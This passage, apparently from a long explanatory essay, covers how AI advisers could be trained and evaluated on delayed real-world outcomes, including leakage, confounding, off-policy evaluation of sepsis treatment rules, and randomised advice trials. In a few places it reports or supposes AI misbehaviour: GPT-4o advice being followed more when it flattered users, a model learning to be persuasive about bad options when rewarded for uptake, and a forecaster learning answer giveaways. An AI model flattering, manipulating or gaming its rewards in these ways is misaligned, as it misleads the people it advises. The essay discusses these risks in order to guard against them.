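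*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of its dated models as a conservative lower bound on how predictable events are. Such a bound is useful for research, but less so for building an adviser. Even if training on ten-year outcomes went well, the developer would have improved a small model from 2016, not the one people would consult today.

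Long horizons also leave fewer independent results. The averaging in the table of advantages works because luck on one event has little to do with luck on the next. But ten thousand people who looked for work in 2017 all went through the same pandemic three years later, so a model could score well on thousands of them by being right about the pandemic. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with elections. A model forecasting the events of 2025 from September 2024 could assume that one candidate would win, and would score very well about half the time. Forecasting the same event at several dates gives a model more practice but does not add outcomes.

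The order of training also causes difficulty, because a model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries. Paleka and colleagues note that sorting the cases by date prevents this, but the model then practises only short forecasts, because it has always just learned from the events leading up to each case. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled training, though their questions included news from as late as a month before the outcome. For nine-year forecasts, a developer would have to keep all results from 2018 to 2026 out of the model while it practised on cases from 2017.

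### How later information leaks in

Leakage is information from after the forecast date that reaches the model and inflates its score. Paleka and colleagues give examples of leakage from the question, the sources and the model itself.

A question's inclusion in a test set can give away its answer. Suppose someone asks in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, and a developer includes the question in a test in 2025 because the answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can only be no. At least 3.8% of one well-known set of forecasting questions had resolved early in this way. Questions written from news reports have another bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. For one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of their selected questions contained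 the answer in their wording. Training on the uncorrected questions made the model worse at forecasting than before, probably because it learned to look for giveaways.

Sources dated before an outcome can still reveal it. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the two became strongly linked only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Some pages had wrong dates, and the search engine's ranking reflected later interest. An employment office's files could have the same problem if staff added notes later under the original date. Chandak and colleagues avoided live search and used fixed monthly news archives. Afifi and colleagues kept live search but put every page through three filters, the last of which used a language model to look for hints of the outcome. Such filters also remove legitimate evidence. In one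 recorded run, the forecasting model was asked to predict, as of June 2026, whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran. The filters rejected two pages, and the model based its reasoning on an article written before the 2024 election.

The model's stated cutoff may be wrong too. One version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023. When a prompt said the cutoff was November, the model gave the date of a mid-November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. The date might have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the safe limit.

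Investors have long known this problem as look-ahead bias. A current model asked to pick shares from the news of 2021 may produce excellent simulated profits, because its training text covers what happened to those companies next. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) notes that such returns often collapse once trading moves past the period covered by the training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) measured the effect by training a separate model for each year's cutoff and comparing trading results with and without later text. Later text raised the average return from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), so most of the return did not depend on it. For another model in the same comparison, the return rose from 5.9 to 9.7, so about two fifths of the apparent return came from look-ahead. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, describes tests that hide asset names and dates so that the model has less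 to recognise.

Look-ahead doesn't always make a measurable difference. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compared how well ordinary models and models trained only on earlier text forecast the American economy from the central bank's statements and minutes. Every advantage from later text in forecasting GDP was too small to detect with the few quarters of data available, which does not rule out a modest effect.

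Even a little leakage can distort a score. Suppose an honest forecast would be 0.4 and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score improves to 0.09. Moving halfway gives three quarters of the possible improvement, and Zhang and Stadie show that this holds for any honest forecast, because the Brier score squares the error. They also show that the standard check for leakage, comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff, doesn't work. It suggested leakage in four of five leading models even when every question had resolved after their cutoffs, because the models' training data was more informative about the months just after the cutoff than about later ones. With better methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the simple comparison had flagged,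 though they could have missed small effects.

Forecasting events that haven't happened yet avoids most of these problems, but a live test of ten-year forecasts would take ten years. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, professional forecasters on Metaculus were still ahead of individual AI systems in live comparisons as of May 2026, and most claims that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters came from tests on past events. Mantic, however, reports that its system, which used models with no special training in forecasting, beat most of the professionals in a live Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025.

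### Predicting an outcome and changing it

*Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as independent of the model, but people ask for advice because they want to change what happens. The confounding that made the training course look harmful in the earlier earnings example can also mislead an adviser whose forecasts are accurate.

Suppose 100 job seekers have identical files. Half are discouraged, which their counsellors can see but which isn't recorded in the files. For discouraged people, the chance of being in steady work after nine years is 40% if they take the job and 50% if they take the course. For the others, it is 70% with the job and 80% with the course. The counsellors send 40 of the 50 discouraged people to the course, but only 10 of the others. Nine years later, 28 of the 50 people who took the course (56%) are in steady work, compared with 32 of the 50 who took the job (64%).

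A model trained on these records gets the best log score by forecasting a 0.56 chance of steady work for people who take the course and 0.64 for people who take the job. Both forecasts are accurate, but an adviser that compared them would recommend the job, even though the course raises everyone's chances by ten points. If the whole group took the course, 65% would end up in steady work, against 55% if they all took the job. These figures are the right basis for advice, but a model that forecast them would have a lower average score on the records, −0.687 instead of −0.670, so training would push it towards the misleading forecasts.

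The same kind of training can teach a model about effects if the cases come from experiments. Besides simulated questions, Bereket and Leskovec used results from a laboratory that had disrupted one gene at a time in human cells. They trained a model to predict whether disrupting a given gene would strongly affect a given trait. On genes it had not trained on, the model's probabilities were on average within about four percentage points of the true frequencies. The experimenters had decided which genes to disrupt, so the results showed what the disruption did. An employment office's ordinary records only show what happened to people under the options its counsellors chose for them, so the office has to use those records to estimate what would have happened under other options.

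## Estimating from records what other advice would have done

Suppose the employment office has records of 1,000 job seekers. Half are strong candidates, who have an 80% chance of ending up in steady work without the course and a 90% chance with it. The other half are weak candidates, whose chances are 30% without it and 40% with it. Counsellors think weak candidates need the course more, so they send 400 of them and only 100 of the strong ones. In the raw records, 50% of the people who took the course are in steady work, against 70% of those who didn't, although the course raised everybody's chances by ten points. This is the same confounding as in the earlier earnings example.

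The office can correct this if it recorded which candidates were strong and which were weak. Counsellors sent strong candidates on the course with a probability of 0.2, so each one who went stands in for five strong candidates. They sent weak candidates with a probability of 0.8, so each one who went stands in for 1.25 weak candidates. In general, each person's weight is one divided by the probability of the option they received.

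| Group | People | In steady work | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted in steady work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, course | 100 | 90 | 5 | 500 | 450 |
| Weak, course | 400 | 160 | 1.25 | 500 | 200 |
| Strong, no course | 400 | 320 | 1.25 | 500 | 400 |
| Weak, no course | 100 | 30 | 5 | 500 | 150 |

After weighting, 650 out of 1,000 people are in steady work with the course and 550 out of 1,000 without it. These match the true rates of 65% and 55%, and the office found them without experimenting on anybody. Developers can use the same weights in training by multiplying the reward from each record by its weight.

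This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the counsellors' choices and the outcome. If the office had not recorded who was strong, it would know only that half of all candidates took the course. Every weight would be 2, and the weighted figures would be 50% and 70% again. Nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out that no statistical test can confirm that the records are complete in this sense. Somebody who knows the field has to judge whether they are.

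Counsellors must also have chosen each option at least sometimes for each kind of person. If they had sent all 500 weak candidates on the course, no weighting could recover how weak candidates do without it. This limits how far past records can correct errors that people share. If every counsellor believes that a certificate is better than a job offer and advises accordingly, the records will include hardly anyone who took the offer, and nine years of earnings data will be of little use for testing the belief. Past records are most useful where counsellors disagreed or changed their minds.

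### One job seeker and a thousand

Even ideal data cannot show what would have happened to a particular job seeker under the other option. Among strong candidates, 80% succeed without the course and 90% with it. The course might help 10% of them and harm nobody, or it might help 20% and harm 10%, who would have done well in a job they turned down. Both possibilities produce the same percentages. Among weak candidates the range is wider, from 10% helped and nobody harmed to 40% helped and 30% harmed, and even a randomised trial with a million people would not narrow either range.

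Whichever possibility is true, 65% of people end up in steady work if everyone takes the course. The value of an advising rule is the average outcome if everyone followed its recommendations. Given the assumptions above, records can identify that value, although they can never identify any individual's counterfactual outcome.

The average is usually enough for training. Reinforcement learning can work even when the reward in a single case is misleading, as long as the rewards are right on average, just as a forecaster can learn to say 70% from events that either happen or don't. But the average can't answer some questions about individuals. A developer who wants an adviser that avoids making anybody worse off, even if that lowers the average outcome, cannot work out from these records how many people the course harms. The office also cannot tell a disappointed client whether the job would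 have turned out better.

### Scoring a rule that nobody followed

Estimating the value of one advising rule from records made under another is called off-policy evaluation, because "policy" is the usual term for an advising rule in reinforcement learning. Suppose that person *i* had the recorded characteristics *xᵢ*, received option *aᵢ* and had the outcome *Yᵢ*. If *μ* gives the probabilities with which counsellors chose each option and *π* gives those of the new rule, the estimated value of the new rule is

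(1/*n*) Σ *wᵢYᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = *π*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / *μ*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

The *wᵢ* are importance weights, which are larger for a record if the new rule would have been more likely than the counsellors to choose the option that the person received. For the rule "send everyone", course-takers get the weights shown in the table and everyone else gets zero. For a rule that sends only weak candidates, the calculation uses the weak candidates who took the course and the strong ones who didn't, and gives an estimate of 60%.

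Another approach is to fit a model that predicts each person's outcome under each option, and then average its predictions for the options that the new rule would choose. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explain that such estimates vary less from sample to sample than importance weighting but can be biased. A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's average prediction and adds a correction, which is the weighted average of the model's errors on the records:

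average prediction + (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢ* × (*Yᵢ* − prediction for *aᵢ*)

Suppose the office's model ignores strength and predicts a 50% chance of steady work for anyone who takes the course. Among the strong course-takers, 90 did better than this prediction by 0.5 and 10 did worse by 0.5, for a total error of +40. Among the weak ones, 160 did better and 240 did worse, for a total of −40. Multiplying these totals by the weights gives 40 × 5 − 40 × 1.25 = 150, or 0.15 per person, which corrects the estimate from 50% to 65%. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 90% and 40%, but the office wrongly gives everyone a weight of 2. The errors in each group sum to zero, so the weights have no effect and the estimate is again 65%. If the office uses both the 50% prediction and the weight of 2, the two groups' errors cancel and the estimate stays at 50%. A cause that is missing from the records usually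 makes both the model and the weights wrong.

Long sequences of decisions cause a different problem. The office makes one recommendation per person, but a hospital may revise a patient's treatment every few hours. The patient's importance weight is then the product of the ratios for all the decisions. Suppose a rule gives one definite recommendation at each of ten steps, and doctors agree with it half the time. Only one patient in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will have received the recommended treatment at every step. Of 10,000 records, about 10 are usable, and one more death among them raises the estimated death rate by ten percentage points. With twenty steps, only about one record in a million would be usable.

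Researchers measure this loss with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which equals the number of records when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single record comes to dominate. Two adjustments can make the estimates less erratic, though neither adds records of patients who received the treatment in question. Researchers can divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*, which introduces some bias, or cap extreme weights, which introduces more.

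### The AI Clinician

Most attempts to learn treatment rules from hospital records in this way concern sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They adjust both repeatedly, without much agreement on the right amounts. The outcome is survival, which hospitals record within about 90 days. The lag is short compared with nine years of earnings, but each patient's treatment involves a long sequence of decisions.

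The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston hospital, sorting patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. They counted how often each treatment in the records led from one state to another over four hours, then calculated which treatments had the best expected result, with survival worth +100 and death −100. On another 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, they estimated the learned rule's value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. The death rate was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations.

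Gottesman and colleagues, who included several of the AI Clinician's developers, warned in the same year that both kinds of evidence could mislead. When they applied a standard learning method to 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database, the resulting rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had been treated aggressively and many had died anyway, so the records contained many bad results from treatment and almost none from leaving patients untreated. As a result, the method overvalued the option that doctors had avoided. The AI Clinician's developers had tried to prevent this by excluding treatments that doctors had rarely given to patients in a particular state.

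Evaluating the learned rules was just as difficult. Of 3,855 test patients, only about 25 had received the treatment that the learned rule recommended at every step. Their records were also unusually short, covering an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. By one standard estimate, the best rule was never to give fluids or vasopressors. Only patients who had received neither could match that rule, and they were less ill to begin with.

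The low death rate among patients whose doses matched the recommendation is weak evidence for a similar reason. When Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between the actual and the recommended dose, deaths were lowest where the gap was zero. But they got much the same curve when the "recommended" doses were random, or were always zero. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients with large gaps were mostly very ill.

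Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician, pointing out that a rule of giving no drugs often scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug rule scored well only because the estimate used the healthiest patients, but argued that this could not explain their own result because the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. This is a good answer to the charge that the system had simply learned to favour healthy patients, but it doesn't rule out that the patients whose treatment matched its advice were unusual in some other way. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. This may be enough to learn about a single decision,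 but if doctors choose a treatment 5% of the time, only about one patient in 8,000 will receive three such treatments in a row. They described the system as nowhere near ready for use with patients.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors used. The ARISE FLUIDS trial has since compared two fixed strategies that differ in the same direction. It randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients to restricted fluids with early vasopressors or to more fluids with later vasopressors, according to St Emlyn's *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*. On the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, doctors commenting on a trial of this comparison noted nearly identical outcomes in the two groups. A rule that adapts to each patient could still do better than either fixed strategy, but the shift in average doses is unlikely to explain an advantage as large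 as the one estimated from the records.

### A language model that recommends sepsis treatment

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, applied off-policy evaluation to Qwen3-4B, a fairly small open language model that they trained to imitate doctors. Given a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, lactate level and other measurements, the model chooses one of five levels of vasopressor and one of five levels of fluid for the next four hours. Because it can answer only with these levels, the researchers can get the exact probability it gives each of the 25 combinations. Off-policy evaluation needs those probabilities, which free-text advice does not supply.

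The system uses outcomes through a separate model, the critic, which is a set of small neural networks trained on the numerical records to estimate how each treatment affects the patient's eventual survival. At each decision, the system draws eight suggestions from the language model. It sets aside those for which the critic's two estimates differ too much, unless that would leave none, and picks the remaining suggestion with the highest estimated value. A treatment that the language model suggests 10% of the time, and that the critic ranks first, will be chosen 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). A treatment that the language model never suggests can't be chosen. Another language model writes an explanation for the doctor after the choice is made, so a persuasive explanation can't affect which treatment the system picks.

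The outcomes therefore never change the language model. Pei and colleagues considered training it directly on survival, but they expected the signal to be too noisy, because a single result at the end of a hospital stay would have had to guide every decision during the stay and every word used to express it.

The researchers trained the system on 4,043 patients and tested it on 500 others, 15.2% of whom had died. A survivor scores up to +1 and a patient who dies scores as low as −1, with later results discounted slightly. The doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the system and 0.667 for the doctors, a difference of 0.214 with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. A second estimate, which uses only a model's predictions, was also higher for the system, at 0.685 against 0.567 for the doctors.

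The weights behind the main result are much less reassuring, because they give an effective sample size of 1.9 patients out of 500, and one patient accounts for two thirds of the total weight. At 47% of decisions, the system was over 20 times more or less likely than the doctors to choose the treatment the patient received, so the researchers capped the ratio at 20. Removing the cap barely changed the estimate, but with so few effective patients, the estimate depends mostly on the model's predictions. The second estimate uses the same predictions, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. The 95% interval is also too narrow, because the researchers calculated it without retraining any of the models.

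The same method gave impossible or implausible scores for other rules. Random treatment scored −1.498, below the lowest possible value, and a version of the system without the disagreement filter scored 1.022, above the highest. The language model before the critic was added scored −0.108, which implies that more than half the patients would die, although the model was trained to copy doctors who lost 15% of their patients. The headline score of 0.88 is also hard to believe if taken literally. Ignoring the discount, it corresponds to a death rate of 6%, so the system would have to prevent more than half of all deaths only by choosing better among treatments that doctors already use. Pei and colleagues say that their values should not be read as changes in mortality.

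They also tried the system on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, where 34% had died. They kept the language model fixed, retrained the critic on local records, and considered only the vasopressor dose. They blended the system's choices with those of the local doctors until no probability ratio exceeded 20. This made the evaluation more reliable but the rule more like the doctors' own practice. The estimated advantage fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the data are consistent with no advantage.

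Replacing the language model with a small numerical network gave similar results on the Boston patients, so the estimated gain came from the critic's selection and not from anything specific to language models. The work provides a way to score a language model's recommendations by the same methods as any other treatment rule. Only a study with new patients could show whether patients would live longer if doctors followed those recommendations.

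### Causes that nobody recorded

Doctors also act on things they see but don't write down, such as how a patient looks or what the family says. If the office suspects its counsellors do the same, it can work out how wrong its estimate could be. Without any assumption about hidden causes, it could be very wrong. The office knows that 250 of the 500 people who took the course found steady work, but the other 500 might all have found steady work after taking it, or none of them might have. If everyone had taken the course, the share in steady work could be anything from 25% to 75%. If no one had taken it, the range is 35% to 85%. The effect of the course therefore lies between −60 and +40 percentage points, which is too wide a range to help the office decide what to recommend.

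To get a narrower range, researchers assume a limit on how strong a hidden cause could be. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a hidden cause can change the odds of a decision by at most a factor *Γ*, and then calculates the worst case. If *Γ* is 1, hidden causes have no influence. The office can increase *Γ* until the course no longer looks better, then ask the counsellors whether anything they left out of the files could have affected their decisions that much.

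When there are many decisions, even a weak hidden cause can make the estimate badly wrong. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect and half of all patients recover because of a hidden advantage. Doctors sense the advantage and are slightly more likely to treat the patients who have it. With *Γ* = 2, they treat these patients 59% of the time at each step and the others 41% of the time. After ten steps, patients with the advantage are 2⁵, or 32, times as likely as the others to have received treatment every time. Off-policy evaluation would put the recovery rate at 97% with constant treatment and 3% with no treatment. The true rate is 50% for both, and more data would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

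The problem is easier if a hidden cause affects only one decision. In sepsis this might be the first choice of antibiotics, before doctors have test results and can follow a standard protocol. In a simulation of that case, Namkoong and colleagues could still tell, for *Γ* as high as 5.6, that giving antibiotics was better, while a cruder calculation failed above 1.75. An office that makes a single recommendation to each job seeker is in a similar position.

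A study of vasopressin, a drug doctors sometimes add to the standard vasopressor, shows how much can depend on hidden causes. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the records of 3,608 patients to learn a rule for when to start the drug, then tested the rule on 10,217 other patients at 227 hospitals. The rule would have recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients in the test, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death were 19% lower, after adjustment for the recorded differences between patients.

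Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the records left out which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. They also report an E-value of 1.46, which means that a hidden factor associated with both vasopressin use and the outcome by a ratio of 1.46 could account for the whole result. Timely antibiotics might well be such a factor. In randomised trials, vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by about 5%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. At the death rate of about 40% in the test data, 19% lower odds mean about a 12% lower risk, close to the most favourable end of that interval. Better timing could explain a larger benefit, since most of the trials weren't designed to test timing. A randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, described in *Protocol and Statistical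 Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, is designed to test it by comparing starting vasopressin at a low and at a high dose of other vasopressors.

### Designing the trial first

Comparisons based on old records can be wrong even when there are no hidden causes. Suppose a useless drug is given six hours after admission, and 100 of 1,000 patients die before they could receive it. Half of the remaining 900 receive the drug, and 20% of each half die later. The death rate is 20% among the 450 who received the drug but about 35% among the 550 who didn't, because the second group includes everyone who died early. An employment office would make the same mistake if it compared people who completed the course with everyone else, since some people drop out because things are going badly.

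Researchers can avoid this by writing down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then copying it as closely as the records allow. This is called target trial emulation. They specify who could have joined, which options they are comparing, when follow-up starts and which outcome counts. Follow-up must start at the same point for both groups, before anyone knows who will survive or finish. *Effect of Early Adjunctive Vasopressin Initiation for Septic Shock Patients*, for example, takes patients diagnosed with septic shock within six hours of entering intensive care, and compares vasopressin within six hours with usual care. A patient who dies after two hours without vasopressin fits both strategies. A common solution is to put a copy of each patient in both groups, drop a copy once the patient's treatment departs from that group's strategy, and reweight the remaining copies to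 make up for those dropped.

Emulated trials often agree with real ones. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to emulate 32 published drug trials. The emulated result fell within the real trial's 95% confidence interval in about two thirds of them, and the correlation between emulated and real results was 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that researchers could copy closely with the claims data, and 0.53 for the other 16.

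Estimates from records have been less reliable for job training. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde took a randomised trial of an American work programme and replaced its control group with people from national surveys. The then-standard statistical methods often failed to reproduce the trial's result. People who enter a training programme differ from others in motivation and recent bad luck, which surveys record poorly, whereas two drugs for the same illness often go to fairly similar patients. Estimates from old records are therefore likely to be less accurate for career advice than for prescriptions, unless the office has recorded why its counsellors recommended what they did.

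### A public policy adopted once

When a whole state adopts a public policy, there may be only one case to learn from. Reweighting is no use here, because there is no group of similar states that adopted the same policy at the same time. Researchers can instead build a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states that followed the same path as the adopting state before the change. They choose weights that are not negative and sum to one, and estimate the effect in a later year *t* as

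outcome in the adopting state in year *t* − Σ *wⱼ* × outcome in state *j* in year *t*

The standard example is California's Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax and funded anti-smoking campaigns from 1989. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller compared California with 38 states that had no similar programme. A weighted average of five of those states closely matched California's earlier cigarette sales, which neither the simple average of all 38 nor any single state did. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in this "synthetic California".

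To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other 38 states as if it had adopted the programme. None had as large a gap relative to the mismatch between the state and its synthetic control beforehand. If the programme had done nothing, California would have come first out of 39 about 2.6% of the time. With only 38 comparison states, even a larger effect could not have produced stronger evidence on this test.

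The method assumes that nothing else changed smoking in California after 1988 without also changing it in the comparison states. That becomes harder to believe as the years pass, so the estimate is least certain at the long horizons that matter most to a ministry. The estimate also provides only one training case and required twelve years of data. A developer could collect hundreds of such estimates for different public policies and train an adviser on them, but each would depend on which comparison states and years to match the researchers chose. Researchers can check those choices against data from before each change, which isn't possible for most expert opinions, but they can't check them against what would have happened afterwards without the change.

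## Randomising advice and following people up

Estimates from old records depend on knowing why counsellors gave the advice they did. An office can make the reason known by choosing its advice partly at random. Suppose an AI adviser estimates that the course is probably better than the job for a certain kind of job seeker, but not by much. The office can have it recommend the course with a probability of 0.8 and the job with a probability of 0.2, record both probabilities, and collect data on everyone's earnings for nine years. The importance weights are then exactly 1.25 for people advised to take the course and 5 for people advised to take the job. Because a random number decided between the two, no hidden cause can have influenced which advice each person received.

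Uneven probabilities protect more people from the advice that looks worse, but they also slow the learning. If the office recommends the course with probability *p*, and outcomes vary equally under both kinds of advice, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to

1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*)

This equals 4 for an even split, 6.25 for 80/20 and about 21 for 95/5. An office therefore needs 56% more people for an 80/20 split than for an even one, and more than five times as many for a 95/5 split.

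The office should randomise only among options that an informed person could defend. This protects the advisees but limits which mistakes a trial can correct. Like past records, a trial can do little to correct a belief that every counsellor shares, because somebody has to doubt the belief enough to allow the trial.

### Being advised and acting on the advice

People often ignore advice, so a trial can measure two different effects. The effect of being advised is the difference in outcomes between people who received different recommendations, whether or not they followed them. The effect of acting on the advice is the difference that taking the recommended action makes.

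Suppose the office randomly advises 1,000 people to take the course and another 1,000 to take the job. In the first group 55% take the course, and in the second 30% do so anyway. Later, 62% of the first group and 60% of the second are in work. The advice has raised uptake by 25 percentage points and employment by 2. To get the effect of acting on it, the office divides one by the other:

effect of acting = effect of advice on the outcome / effect of advice on uptake = 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08

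The course therefore raised employment by 8 points among the people whose decision the advice changed. The table shows one set of figures that would produce this result.

| Type of job seeker | Number per 1,000 | In work if advised to take the job | In work if advised to take the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the course whatever the advice | 300 | 210 | 210 |
| Takes the course only if advised to | 250 | 140 | 160 |
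| Never takes the course | 450 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 620 |

The advice can affect only the people in the second row, where it puts 20 more of the 250 in work. The office can't tell which people belong in that row, and it learns nothing about how the course affects the other 750.

Besides a fair lottery, the calculation assumes that the advice changes what some people do, that one person's advice doesn't affect another person's outcome, and that the advice affects employment only through the course. If hearing "you should retrain" also made people more confident in interviews, and this alone raised employment by 1 point, the course would account for only 1 of the 2 points and its true effect would be 4 points, not 8. Dividing by 0.25 also multiplies any error in the numerator by four, including error due to chance.

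Finally, the formula requires that nobody do the opposite of what the adviser recommends. Suppose the advice persuades 30% of people to take the course but puts off another 5% who would otherwise have taken it. Uptake still rises by 25 percentage points. If the course raises employment by 8 points in the first group and 20 in the second, the formula gives an effect of 5.6 points, which is lower than the true effect in either group.

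Rewarding a model based on the outcomes of randomly advised people trains it on the effect of being advised. This is the adviser's actual effect, but it depends on both how good the option is and how persuasively the advice is worded. An excellent option that hardly anyone takes up will earn almost no reward. A developer can add a reward for uptake, but the model may then learn to be persuasive about bad options too.

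### Coin tosses for major decisions

Economists can't order randomly chosen people to quit their jobs or leave their partners, so Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change and tails meant not making one. In about a year people made 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them about whether to quit a job. Levitt surveyed the users two and six months later, and also surveyed friends or relatives some of them had named.

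After two months, people who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely than the others to have made the change. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or going back to school, the difference was 11 percentage points. Six months after the toss, people who had made an important change were 1.0 points happier, on a ten-point scale, than people who hadn't. That difference could reflect the kind of people who make changes rather than the effect of changing. Levitt therefore used the coin toss as random advice, and estimated that an important change raised happiness at six months by 2.15 points, with a standard error of 0.65. The estimate at two months was 0.55 points, with a standard error of 0.50, which is consistent with no effect.

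Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes. Counsellors may well share that caution, and an adviser trained on their ratings would then learn to be too cautious too. Training on outcomes from randomised advice could correct this, though the outcomes in Levitt's study were people's own reports of how they felt, collected only six months later.

The results for single decisions are much less certain. The estimated effect of quitting a job was 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3. For going back to school it was almost exactly zero, with a standard error of 1.3, so a large benefit and a large harm are both possible. For moving house, the coin toss changed the share of people who had moved after two months by only 0.4 percentage points. Dividing by so small a number gave an estimated gain of 56 points on the ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451, and randomised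 advice would have the same problem if hardly anyone followed it.

The participants were mostly followers of Levitt's popular books and podcasts who were willing to let a coin influence their lives. They also found the decision hard, and random advice is easiest to defend for such people. The estimate doesn't apply to someone who is happy in their job and isn't thinking of leaving.

Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, though part of the fall was because the study ended before 3,655 people were due their second survey. Among participants whose friend reported that they had followed the coin, 86% completed the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those whose friend reported that they hadn't. Levitt calculated that this difference could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behaviour. There was no sign that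 happy people were more likely to respond if they had got heads, which would have been a more serious problem for the happiness estimate. In the published version, Levitt (2020) added that people whose coin toss came up in favour of change were also more likely to think they had made the right decision.

### Personal advice from GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, has run a randomised trial of personal advice from a chatbot. The trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the British population, in July 2025. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

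In eight of the groups, people discussed a problem within their chosen topic. These groups covered every combination of three instructions to the model: whether to stress safety, whether to give concrete steps, and whether to use the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked about hobbies or interests instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants answered a second survey.

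Of the people who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. Access to personal details raised this figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, but the other two instructions made no clear difference. GPT-4o also gave advice to the hobby group, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it. People were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. In an exploratory analysis, they were more likely to follow it when the model had flattered them more. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to be wary of rewarding a model when people follow its advice.

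The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, sleep, work and social life, into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. By the second survey the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The groups that gave the model their personal details did slightly better than the other advice groups, but no better than the hobby group. About 6–8% of people in each group had developed noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression, with no clear difference between groups.

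Without the hobby group, the advice might have looked beneficial. People who said they had followed it gained 0.11 more in well-being by the second survey than people who hadn't. But in the hobby group, the same difference was 0.17. People who were already prepared to make changes may have been more likely both to act on advice and to feel better, or participants may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

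In the trial, one conversation about a problem did not improve well-being more than one about hobbies over the next few weeks. Every group talked to the chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who didn't talk to it. Two or three weeks is also too short for most careers advice to produce results. Participants reported their own behaviour, and they were a general sample, not people in crisis. The researchers also added a filter that replaced potentially harmful messages, which made up 0.09% of the total.

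Another limitation for training is that the researchers randomised the kind of conversation, not the recommendation, so the results can't show whether "ask for a promotion" was better advice than "look for another job". The formula for the effect of acting on advice can't show this either, because following advice meant different things in different groups, such as seeing a doctor in one and trying a new recipe in another.

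### AI advice for Kenyan businesses and clinics

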